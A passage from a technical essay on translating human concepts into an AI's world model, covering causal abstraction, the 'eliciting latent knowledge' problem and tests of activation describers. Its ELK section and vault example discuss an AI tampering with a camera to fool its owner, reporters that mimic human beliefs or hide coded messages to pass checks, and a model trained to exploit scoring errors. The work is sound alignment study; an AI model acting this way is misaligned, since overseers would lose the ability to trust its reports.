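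He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random matrices and improved them little by little, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

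| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the desired result. If the goal had been the old cell 3, the same map would give 1 to the new cell 4 and about ½ to the middle cell. That is also acceptable, but it involves a choice, because the old cell 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and these are different cells in the longer corridor.

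The map is less accurate than the result for the right end suggests. In the new model, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. If we go through the old model instead, the new cell 2 becomes the old cell 2, a step right leads to the old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ turns this into the new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and the correct cell 3 with probability only 0.283. De Blanc's remark that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state holds for the old cells, each of which comes back to itself at least 85% of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 28% of the time. The goal translated well because it was at a place that the sensors can distinguish.

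De Blanc acknowledged that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

The procedure also fails in the original vault if the screen is the only sensor. Suppose the AI's state is one in which the diamond is gone and a picture of it hangs in front of the lens. The correct translation is the owner's state "diamond stolen". But in that state the owner's model predicts a blank screen with certainty, while the AI's model predicts that the screen will show a diamond. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the procedure can never settle on the correct translation, and its check on the readings favours "diamond safe". De Blanc wanted goals to concern the environment rather than the agent's inputs, but his map still relies on those inputs to decide what the old states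 meant.

### Agents with different senses

In De Blanc's problem, the two models share actions and sensors, which makes it what Wentworth calls the easy version. If two agents have the same inputs and outputs, one can look for latent variables that play the same role in both models. The problem is much messier when the inputs differ. For example, if one network learns from ordinary photographs and another from infrared ones, something the first has to infer may be visible in the second's images. One then has to locate one agent's inputs and outputs in the other's model, or both agents' inputs and outputs in a third model, before translating any variable.

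In Wentworth's example, you hire someone to study a system with three key variables, A, B and C, and they report that X is 2.438. You can't use the number until you know which of your variables, if any, X corresponds to. Scientists who study different parts of a bacterium face the same problem on a larger scale. Some have to model how chemicals spread through space, while others need only overall concentrations, and someone has to fit the results together.

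In principle, a sufficiently detailed model of the physical world would connect them all, but Wentworth observes that people don't seem to need one. They routinely pass concepts to each other without sharing any low-level model, and they talked about rivers for thousands of years before anyone knew what water was made of. He concludes that translating between ontologies shouldn't require a shared low-level model either.

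That is a good reason to keep looking for a method, but weaker evidence that the method would work between people and AIs. Two people have similar eyes, brains and childhoods, so they may start with nearly the same ontology and need little translation. The owner who watches a screen and the AI that listens to a radio may not start with such similar ontologies.

### What weaker maps preserve

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) relaxes the definition of abstraction by dropping the requirement that the detailed model account for every variable in the coarse one. A causal embedding maps a detailed model into one part of a coarser model, and several detailed models can each cover a different part.

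Their example is a forest. The coarse model has four variables: humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One research group has modelled hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another has modelled wolves, eagles, two species of deer, and squirrels. The first group's model has no predators, and the second's has no humans. Adding wolves and eagles together gives predators, and adding the two deer species together gives deer, so the two models together cover all four variables in the coarse model. A simulation used 2,000 data points from one model and 4,000 from the other. The combined data gave a better estimate of how deer and squirrel numbers vary together (a KL divergence of 0.22 from the truth) than either set alone (0.34 and 0.77).

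An embedding guarantees only that the models' graphs agree on the mapped variables. If one mapped variable influences another in the detailed model, directly or through variables left out of the map, it must also do so in the coarse model, and vice versa. The same holds for common causes. The sizes of the effects may still differ, and one has to measure that error separately. Even if all the errors are zero, more than one coarse model may fit. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model is unique once the detailed models together constrain every arrow and every common cause.

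Embeddings help with ghosts because a person's model can keep them as unmapped variables while the AI's model covers the rest. The condition on common causes still applies, so if the person believes that ghosts bring both storms and illness, the AI's model needs some common cause of the two, though it needn't be a ghost. Embeddings don't help with the straddling zone, because every coarse variable in the map must still be a function of detailed ones, and D isn't a function of Z.

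D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, consider two agents, neither of whom has the finer model. In their toy example, one agent's model is the chain X → Z → Y and the other's is P → W → T → L. Both have the same causal abstraction, U → M. To communicate, the first agent projects what it knows onto U and M, and the second re-expresses this in terms of P, W, T and L. The result must preserve the probabilities for U and M, including under interventions. Everything else about the first agent's model is lost, and the second has to fill in the detail itself. If the message passes through further agents, each link filters it again, so what arrives can depend on the route.

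So an AI could learn a person's values this way only insofar as the values depend on U and M. If a shared variable had to take the same value for the owner and the radio-tracking AI in every state, it would be the common coarsening, which is constant.

The framework doesn't quite impose that requirement, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to locate values. It compares probability distributions, not values in particular cases. Suppose one agent's model is about a fair coin in Rome and the other's is about a fair coin in Boston. Both abstract to a model with a single fair coin, and their distributions agree, although nobody can learn anything about one coin by observing the other. D'Acunto and Battiloro assume that the agents are describing the same system, but the question here is whether two variables concern the same part of it.

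They also regard the search for one true causal model as misguided, since every model belongs to some agent with a limited view, and they expect global facts to emerge where neighbouring agents agree. The sequel, *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025), made the idea learnable from data and tested it on a simulated trading system with five agents. To do so, it reintroduced refinement by requiring one model in each linked pair to be an abstraction of the other.

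## Is a match that holds only in some contexts good enough?

Even without an exact abstraction, two models may agree for most purposes. The original vault's owner and the AI disagree in only one of eight input settings, which an engineer might call good enough. Whether it is depends on which settings the match leaves out and whether the AI's own actions can bring them about.

### Four kinds of partial match

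A match can cover only some inputs, some interventions or some of the human's variables, and it can be approximate.

| What is limited | Formal device | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Human variables | A partial map that leaves some of them without a counterpart | D has a counterpart, but the screen doesn't |
| Inputs | The largest set of inputs on which the models agree | Every setting except a thief, an open door and a picture |
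| Interventions | A list of allowed interventions | Anything but hanging the picture |
| Accuracy | A distance between the results of the two routes | Wrong about the screen on one night in 200 |

(The last figure assumes an unbolted door, a thief every second night and a picture one night in a hundred.)

Zennaro describes several kinds of partial map. A map can cover only the relevant variables of the fine model, or it can leave some variables of the coarse model without a counterpart. It can also drop some outcomes as limit cases and rescale the probabilities of the others, although none of the definitions in the 2022 review did this. If a person's utility is a sum, an AI can still compare plans on the terms that the map covers, but if it is a product, such as the diamond's safety times the vault's good luck, a missing factor leaves the utility undefined.

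Partial coverage can also make a match look better than it is. If we leave the screen out of the owner's model, reading D from S has no errors in any state. If we instead leave out thieves and bolts and keep the screen, reading D from V has no errors either. So the choice of what to leave out determines which of the owner's beliefs we treat as the mistake.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used a graph to look for the inputs on which a proposed algorithm was an exact abstraction of a network. Each vertex was one of 1,000 examples from a task about pairs of sentences, and two examples were connected if swapping internal values between them worked in both directions. The largest set of examples that were all connected to each other was the largest set on which the abstraction was exact.

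Most definitions of abstraction include a list of allowed interventions. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give one reason, which is that in the ideal gas law it isn't clear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) require the models to match only on particular kinds of question. A coarse model can match a fine one on what people would observe without matching it on what would follow an intervention, or on what would have happened if things had been different. A match on observations alone would let an AI predict what the owner will see, but it wouldn't help the AI choose what to do.

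### Who checks that the context still holds?

While P is 0, reading D from S works for every intervention on the diamond and the screen. Once P is 1, it works only while the diamond is there. If S is 0, the map gives D = 0 and C = 1, which the owner's model rules out. In the AI's terms, the restriction is that this reading is reliable only while P = 0. The owner can't state this restriction because the owner's model has no P. The closest the owner could come is "as long as the screen matches the diamond", which is useless to someone who relies on the screen to find out about the diamond.

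The owner can't check whether the restriction holds either, because a theft with the picture up looks exactly like a night with no theft. Designers could check for pictures if they thought of them, but they won't anticipate every case. The remaining option is to rely on the AI, which has the variable needed for the check but may also be planning to hang the picture.

The AI can do some checking without a name for P, because it has both models and can compare their predictions for each plan. For a thief, an open door and a picture, the owner's model gives D = 0 and C = 0. The AI's model gives D = 0 and C = 1 if the AI reads D from S, and D = 1 and C = 1 if it reads D from V. Both results differ from the owner's, so the comparison reveals a problem whichever reading the AI uses. An AI using the first reading can also report, in the owner's own terms, that the diamond will be gone and the screen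 will still show it. The owner's model rules out this combination, but the owner can understand it and object.

This check is only as reliable as the AI's own model, and someone has to make sure the AI runs it honestly. It also misses any failure that leaves the human's variables consistent with one another. If S recorded only whether something diamond-shaped was in the vault, for example, and the AI swapped the diamond for a glass copy, both routes would give D = 1 and C = 1.

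### Worst cases and averages

Beckers and colleagues measure how far a match is from exact by comparing the two routes for every input setting e and every allowed intervention i:

error = min over τ_U of max over e and i of dist( τ(M_L(e, i)), M_H(τ_U(e), ω_τ(i)) ).

Here dist is a distance between states of the coarse model. The minimum is for the best way of translating inputs, and the maximum is for the worst remaining case. An error of 0 means an exact τ-abstraction. The user chooses the distance and can give no weight to variables they don't care about. The running example is Chalupka and colleagues' model of El Niño, which reduces maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the Pacific to one variable each. It predicts the effects of wind only approximately, and Beckers and colleagues think the same is true of most scientific models.

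If the inputs have probabilities, one can average the error over inputs instead of taking the worst one, or compute the probability that the error is at least β. Both versions still use the worst intervention. A third version also averages over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but someone who sets the room to 70°F doesn't expect that. If the heater has a fan, that outcome is very unlikely, so it should hardly count against the abstraction.

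These choices give very different results for the vault. Suppose the door is unbolted, a thief comes half the time, and the AI can do nothing or hang the picture. The AI reads D from S, and the distance is how many of the owner's two variables, D and C, differ between the two routes. ω_τ translates hanging the picture as no intervention, so hanging it counts as one way of doing nothing. Suppose the AI has hung the picture one time in a hundred.

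| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst input, worst intervention | 1 |
| Average over inputs, worst intervention | 0.5 |
| Chance of an error of at least 1, worst intervention | 0.5 |
| Average over inputs and over ways of doing nothing | 0.005 |

The last measure is reasonable for a heater, because a fan circulates the air regardless of what anyone is measuring. But an AI can choose to put the picture up every night, and then the relevant figure is 0.5. So if an AI selects its own actions, it may be acceptable to average over inputs, but not over the AI's options. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also takes the worst case over interventions.

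A low error can be worthless if designers may also adjust the coarse model. In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) point out that a model with one variable and one possible value always has an error of 0. They propose minimising the error plus λ times the information lost, where λ sets the balance between the two. In their example, a model of stress, smoking and lung cancer is reduced to smoking and cancer, with an error of 0 and an information loss of about 0.44. This matters for human values because designers have to construct much of the person's model and could always improve the match by deleting whatever the AI's model fails to fit.

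### How errors add up along a chain

An AI's model might reach the owner in two steps, through a simplified version that engineers can inspect. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that whether two good approximations in a row always make a fairly good one depends on how one measures the error.

In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and each has settings from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the second machine's influence, and the next removes the first machine's too. With both machines at 100, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The overall divergence is 1.52, well above their sum of 0.61. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final one gives about 1%. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01%,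 but their formulas give about 1%.) They also construct cases where the error in each step is arbitrarily small but the overall error is arbitrarily large.

Their own measure doesn't have this problem. Imagine that a fair coin decides which of two models produces a result, and that you see the result but not the coin. The more you can learn about the coin from the result, the further apart the models are. The error is the square root of that information, under the intervention that makes it largest. They prove that the error of a chain is never more than the sum of the errors of its steps. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the chain's error is 0.37.

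Rischel and Weichwald prefer this measure to letting the user choose a distance, because that choice requires deciding how important the coarse variables are before anyone knows whether they are any good. That objection is fair in science but weaker here, because the coarse variables belong to a person who can say which ones matter. Their measure counts a wrong prediction about the screen as heavily as one about the diamond, and the owner presumably wouldn't. The measure also assumes a fixed distribution over ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, so the bound no longer applies if the AI changes that distribution.

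### Grouping states that behave differently

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) allows groupings like total cholesterol, whose parts have different effects, by representing the detail lost in grouping as randomness.

They describe two insurance companies that sell the same three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst groups plans 1 and 2 together as "cheap" and wants to know how buying a cheap plan affects claims. There is no single answer, so Xia and Bareinboim treat "buy a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two, in the proportions that each company normally sells. The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so 80% of its cheap plans are plan 1. A claim then succeeds with probability

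0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The second company sells them the other way round, which gives 0.26. The coarse model also needs a new arrow from the company to the claim. In the fine model, the company affects claims only through the plan, but once the plans are merged, knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer has. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives the correct answer to every coarse question, including questions about what would have happened otherwise, provided that coarse interventions have this random meaning.

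We can treat the vault's picture the same way, by moving P into the random inputs of the owner's model. The owner's equation for the screen then becomes "the screen matches the diamond, except that a missing diamond still appears one time in a hundred". This improves the model because it gives the owner a reason to doubt the screen without requiring a variable for pictures.

But the figure holds only while the AI isn't hanging pictures, just as 0.74 holds only for customers who buy in the usual way. If an AI told to buy a cheap plan from the first company picks plan 2, the customer's chance is 0.1. The method works for forecasts and for actions whose details someone else chooses in the usual proportions.

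### Different models for different inputs

A network may also use different algorithms for different inputs, so that no single algorithm fits all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It learned to do this perfectly, and they wanted to know what its layers hold partway through the calculation.

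One hypothesis is that a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers. Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. Replacing the base's partial sum, 6, with the source's, 12, should change the answer from 14 to 20. Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers had its own location that passed tests like this. By layer 11, only the complete sum had one. In between, each hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum succeeded on some swaps and failed on others. If 70% of swaps succeed, the overall IIA doesn't show whether the hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

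The method assigns inputs to hypotheses as follows:

1. For each hypothesis, test swaps between every pair of inputs. A pair scores 1 if both directions succeed, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do, and add them to a set one at a time for as long as the set's average score stays at or above a chosen accuracy.
3. Give the largest set to its hypothesis, remove those inputs, and repeat with the others.
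4. Give any remaining inputs to a trivial model, in which one variable holds the final answer and the output copies it. This model is always accurate but explains nothing about how the network gets the answer.

Coverage is the share of inputs that aren't assigned to the trivial model. Requiring higher accuracy lowers it. In a second task with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)", no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs at 100% accuracy, but one combination of hypotheses covered 48 (75%) and another covered 56 (88%). At 80% accuracy, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, whether alone or combined. In layer 7 on the addition task, combining hypotheses also increased coverage at accuracies of 90% and above but made no difference at 80%.

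This is good evidence that several local matches can fit a network better than one global match, but weaker evidence that they would carry over to new situations. The procedure picks out the inputs on which a hypothesis succeeded, so lucky successes raise the coverage. For the logical task, the search for matching locations used 4,096 training swaps. The 64 inputs form 4,096 ordered pairs, so the search had probably already used most of the swaps in the final test. The procedure also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for classifying new ones. That hardly matters for a task with 64 inputs that anyone can read, but the vault's owner would need a rule that mentions P.

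### The nearest translation, or an error report?

When a match fails, an AI can act on the nearest translation or report an error and leave the decision to people. A historical example gives some support to acting on the nearest translation. In the 1840s, London's sanitary reformers blamed cholera on bad air. Bad air in their sense does not exist, but an adviser who knew about germs could have served them well by taking it to mean infectious waste. Reporting that the term had no translation would have been much less helpful. An AI that insisted on exact matches would stop at nearly every human concept. Stopping can be harmful, because the thief may come before the owner replies, and an owner with no concept of the problem may have nothing useful to say about it.

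In the same episode, the closest match to "bad air" in everyday experience was the smell. London's sewer commissioners got rid of the smell by flushing cesspools into the Thames, which many people drank from. The translation with the smallest measured error isn't always the one closest to what people care about, as when V came out slightly ahead of S as a natural latent.

The best reason to report errors is Goodhart's law, since an AI searching for good plans will find the places where its translation fails. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans and its translation is right about 990 of them, none worth more than 0.9. It rates the other ten at 1, although they are worth only 0.5. The AI will carry out one of those ten, even though its translation is right about 99% of the plans. The nearest translation is easier to defend in an AI that only answers questions about plans people have already chosen,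 as long as it says how uncertain it is.

Some of the disagreement comes down to what asking costs. Suppose bolting the door is worth 0.9, and another plan is worth 1 if the match holds and 0 if it fails. Asking costs 0.01 and reveals which is the case. The AI should go ahead without asking only if the expected loss from a failure is smaller than the cost of asking:

(chance of failure) × 0.9 < 0.01,

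which means a chance of failure below about 1.1%. If nobody can answer, the AI has to choose between the plan and the bolt, and the plan is better only if the chance of failure is below 10%. In either case, the AI has to estimate that chance for the plan its search has picked out, not for plans in general.

A local match is enough when the plan keeps the world in contexts where the match holds. If the AI bolts the door, the diamond stays in the vault and the screen shows it, whether or not a thief comes and whether or not there is a picture. The two models agree in all four cases, so the AI doesn't have to know anything about P or settle whether D means S or V, because both are 1.

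Leaving the door open is different because the owner would need evidence that there is no picture, from a source the AI can't influence, such as a guard who inspects the lens. That evidence would also have to stay current for as long as the plan runs. This is manageable for one night, and for a mistake that someone can undo in the morning. But if a plan runs for years and changes many things at once, a check at the start would show very little about whether the match still held at the end.

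## Can translating a human variable be told apart from simulating the human?

The vault's owner would not need a guard at the lens if the AI truthfully said whether the diamond is still there. The AI has this information because its model contains S. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such an answer from an AI eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their 2021 report argues that the obvious training method might instead produce an AI that gives whatever answer a person watching the screen would believe.

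### The predictor and the reporter

In the ELK report, a predictor uses the video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict the rest of the video. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. An extra output of the same network, called the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as ones where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

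Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people reason with different networks of variables. A direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

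The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. People chose training cases they could judge correctly, so training does not favour the translator. Any human mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, just as the teacher's mistakes favoured reading D as V.

Better training data can rule out some reporters that simulate humans, but not all of them. Someone could tamper with the camera to fool onlookers, then supply the right answer for training. This would penalise a reporter that copies the onlookers, but not one that copies an ideal onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of. If AI assistants help people understand more, the reporter can copy the assisted people instead. It would then go wrong only on tricks that rely on facts missing even from the assisted people's model, and nobody can label those cases.

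### Christiano's two formulas

Christiano had already expressed the difference formally before the report. Each model has a set of possible histories, a probability distribution over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. Let x be a history in the AI's model, y a history in the human's, o what the camera shows and q a question. The two reporters then give these answers:

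- Direct translator: Answer(q, τ(P_AI(x | o)))
- Human simulator: Answer(q, P_H(y | o))

The translator draws its conclusions in the AI's model and uses τ to carry them over to the human's. The simulator draws them in the human's model from the start. This also amounts to a map between the models, by an indirect route:

τ*(x) = P_H(y | O_H(y) = O_AI(x)).

τ* computes what the camera would show in the AI's history, then finds the human histories that would look the same on camera. So if the diamond is gone and the picture is up, τ* gives D = 1.

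Christiano worried that training would find τ* because τ* requires only the human's model, while τ may need a long definition of each human concept in the AI's terms. He was less worried about the detail that a correct τ leaves out. A person who has never heard of bacteria can still learn from the AI that Alice will fall ill. He tentatively thought that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences people do understand.

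Christiano also considered a remedy that closely resembles causal abstraction. Let t be a change that people can describe, such as turning the camera slightly to the left, and let f_AI and f_H give its effect in each model. A good map should satisfy

τ(f_AI(t, x)) = f_H(t, τ(x)).

Christiano found this idea appealing but couldn't make it work. Someone has to learn how each change affects the AI's internal state, which is hard to do without going through the observations again, and that brings back τ*.

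### Remedies and counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats research on the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation only has to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case.

One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of the human, while a translator that answers only questions about diamonds needs just a few definitions. This can fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the definition of "the diamond is in the vault" might be longer than the entire human model, which doesn't grow with the predictor.

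Penalising computation seems more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator must run inference in the human's model for every question. But if the training questions need only easy reasoning, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator needs more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample weaker than their others and acknowledged that a clever choice of hard questions might overcome it.

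"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation, since the predicted video comes last. Its counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera to show a diamond for ever, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter penalised for using later results would therefore rely on what people will believe and answer "safe".

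Another way to catch a simulator is to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, because a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. As we saw, a reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. A popular proposal was to reward answers that help another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's state, because random answers wouldn't help.

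The counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its answers. Even if it can only answer yes or no, it will be asked questions that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and it can encode a message in those answers. Whether someone has tampered with the camera may be another such question.

Demski's entry used interventions. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe. The trainers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the answer to "no", let the predictor finish its calculation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. With a direct translator, the change would remove the diamond and the screen would go blank.

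A dishonest reporter could pass this test by monitoring one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded description of the intended change and gives the answers a person would expect after that change. Writing the coded description alters the state less than removing the diamond would, so the search for the smallest change finds the coded description. The maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues pass their tests similarly, by sending mixed states to whatever unused state gives the right output.

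### Counting failures in the vault

These tricks work only if the map can use any part of the AI's state. In the vault, we can exclude them by requiring the map to read D from a single variable. The translator's map reads D from S, and the simulator's map reads it from V, the light at the lens. Both maps copy T, K and C, and both are exact when P = 0.

We can count how often each map fails across all eight settings of T, K and P. The middle variable is S for the translator and V for the simulator, and fixing it corresponds to fixing D in the owner's model. In each setting, we leave the middle variable alone or fix it at 0 or 1, and do the same with C, which gives nine interventions per setting and 72 cases in total. A map fails in a case if its values for D and C differ from those in the owner's model.

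The translator fails in five cases and the simulator in three. In all five of the translator's failures, the picture is up, the diamond is missing and C is left alone, so the screen shows a diamond when the owner's model predicts a blank. One of the five is an ordinary theft, and the other four come from fixing S at 0. The simulator fails only when a thief comes through an open door with the picture up and V is left alone. V is then 1, but the owner's first equation gives D = 0. The three failures differ only in whether C is left alone or fixed at one or the other of its two values.

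A search for the best causal fit would therefore choose the simulator. It would make the same choice if it counted wrong variables instead of failed cases, since the translator gets five variables wrong and the simulator four. Without interventions, each map fails once. The simulator does better under interventions because fixing D overrides the owner's equation for D, which V violates, but not the equation for the screen, which S violates.

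We now add the scale from the earlier variant. We can also leave its reading, W, alone or fix it, which gives 216 cases. The maps must now get W right too. The table shows where the failures occur, and its last two columns are for an AI that can make both instruments give false readings.

| Middle variable | Screen only: translator | Screen only: simulator | With scale: translator | With scale: simulator | Both fooled: translator | Both fooled: simulator |
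|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 of 72 | 3 of 72 | 15 of 216 | 33 of 216 | 25 of 216 | 9 of 216 |

Adding the scale reverses the order. The scale always agrees with S, so the translator has no new kind of failure, though each old failure now appears three times. The simulator has 24 new failures, all with V fixed and W left alone. For example, fixing V at 0 blanks the screen but leaves the diamond's weight on the scale, whereas in the owner's model a missing diamond changes both.

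Twelve of the simulator's 33 failures occur when there is no picture, and the translator never fails in those cases. Engineers could therefore find these twelve on an ordinary night, even if they had never thought of pictures, by changing the AI's variable for light and checking whether its predicted scale reading also changed.

This test stops working if the AI can fake both instruments' readings at once. Suppose P is now a trick that hangs the picture and also puts a lead weight on the scale, and let V be the combined appearance that reaches the two instruments, so that C = V and W = V. The translator then fails in 25 cases and the simulator in nine, and both maps are exact whenever the trick is off. More instruments help only if there is at least one whose reading the AI can't fake. Christiano and colleagues preferred not to rely on adding sensors, which they thought could become an endless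 contest with the AI.

### Models that describe another model's state

Researchers can use language models to test the distinction in cases where they know the right answer. Several groups have built describers, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and put their content into words. A describer has the role of the reporter, but it could work like a simulator by recovering the other model's input text and then producing its own assessment of that text.

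In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that standard tests couldn't rule this out. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A describer trained to answer questions about activations from the model Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text but no activations.

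The researchers then trained a model on biographies of invented people whom the describers had never encountered. Both describers tested scored zero on all six attributes they were asked about, including country and favourite food. In another version, the researchers used realistic names but shuffled the attributes. The describers' answers matched what the names would suggest better than what the model had learned. The describers were answering from their own beliefs, as a human simulator answers from the human's.

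A secret is a better test because a model can't guess it from general knowledge. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer any question about activations. In one test, they had to find a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state. However, a question can suggest an answer to the model being asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar question-answering models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten points, and the models sometimes confidently invented answers.

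Their main method trains two models together. A describer turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original, so it uses no questions or human answers about what the activations mean. Christiano and colleagues worried about an incentive to copy human beliefs. This training removes that incentive, but it doesn't ensure that the describer's words mean what they appear to mean.

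Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, under a system prompt in which even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description referred to something the model used, because the test measured the model's behaviour rather than the describer's other answers. A similar edit to a poem's planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

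The method also helped AI auditors find the hidden aim of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers. Auditors using the describer could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the describer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it already had that model's knowledge. Given what Li and colleagues found, some of the success may have come from this knowledge instead of the activations the describer received. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the aim, but it makes the audit weaker evidence of translation.

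The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce them. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned suspicion of being tested less often, or just as often, in all eleven tests. This is the expected direction, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believed anything.

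A hidden code is another risk, as it was for the prize entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), however, reports that pairs of describers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. In these codes, the reconstruction depended on false wording. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a description contains enough information, but not that a person reading it would learn the truth.

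The best evidence that describers can go beyond the text is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried.

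So the activations seem to contain knowledge that Qwen3-8B doesn't use when asked directly. Alternatively, the describer may recover much of the text and have become better than Qwen3-8B at judging it. The larger model Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text, so these questions would be a poor test of hidden knowledge in a model that capable.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and a judge tried to predict the result from a description. Scores rose early in the describer's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised them further. The activations may contain little information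 about what the model would have done otherwise. This is a serious gap for causal abstraction, which depends on what would happen if something were changed.

### Changing the state and asking again

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the one with the light and the scale. They trained small language models to report their own internal values, such as a single neuron's activation when the model reads a certain word. This variable is far simpler than a diamond's safety, but researchers know exactly where it is and can set it to any value.

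Ordinary training produced reports that closely matched the true values on new text. Tang and colleagues then replaced the value while the model was running. A model that read the neuron would report the new value. Reports often followed the change for signals in early layers close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86, but they didn't follow it at all for most signals in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually goes with it, a failure the researchers call causal bypass. A human simulator fails in the same way, since it estimates the diamond's safety from the screen.

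They fixed most of the problem by also making such replacements during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replaced value. This did not make the ordinary reports less accurate, and it helped most on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. A model trained this way could report a neuron's value at new positions in a text, but not the values of neurons or layers missing from its training.

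This is the clearest experimental success at distinguishing reading a variable from estimating it, and it depends on knowing where the variable is. For D, engineers would first have to decide whether to set S or V. If they chose V, training would produce a reporter that faithfully tracks the light at the lens.

### Models that know better than their answers

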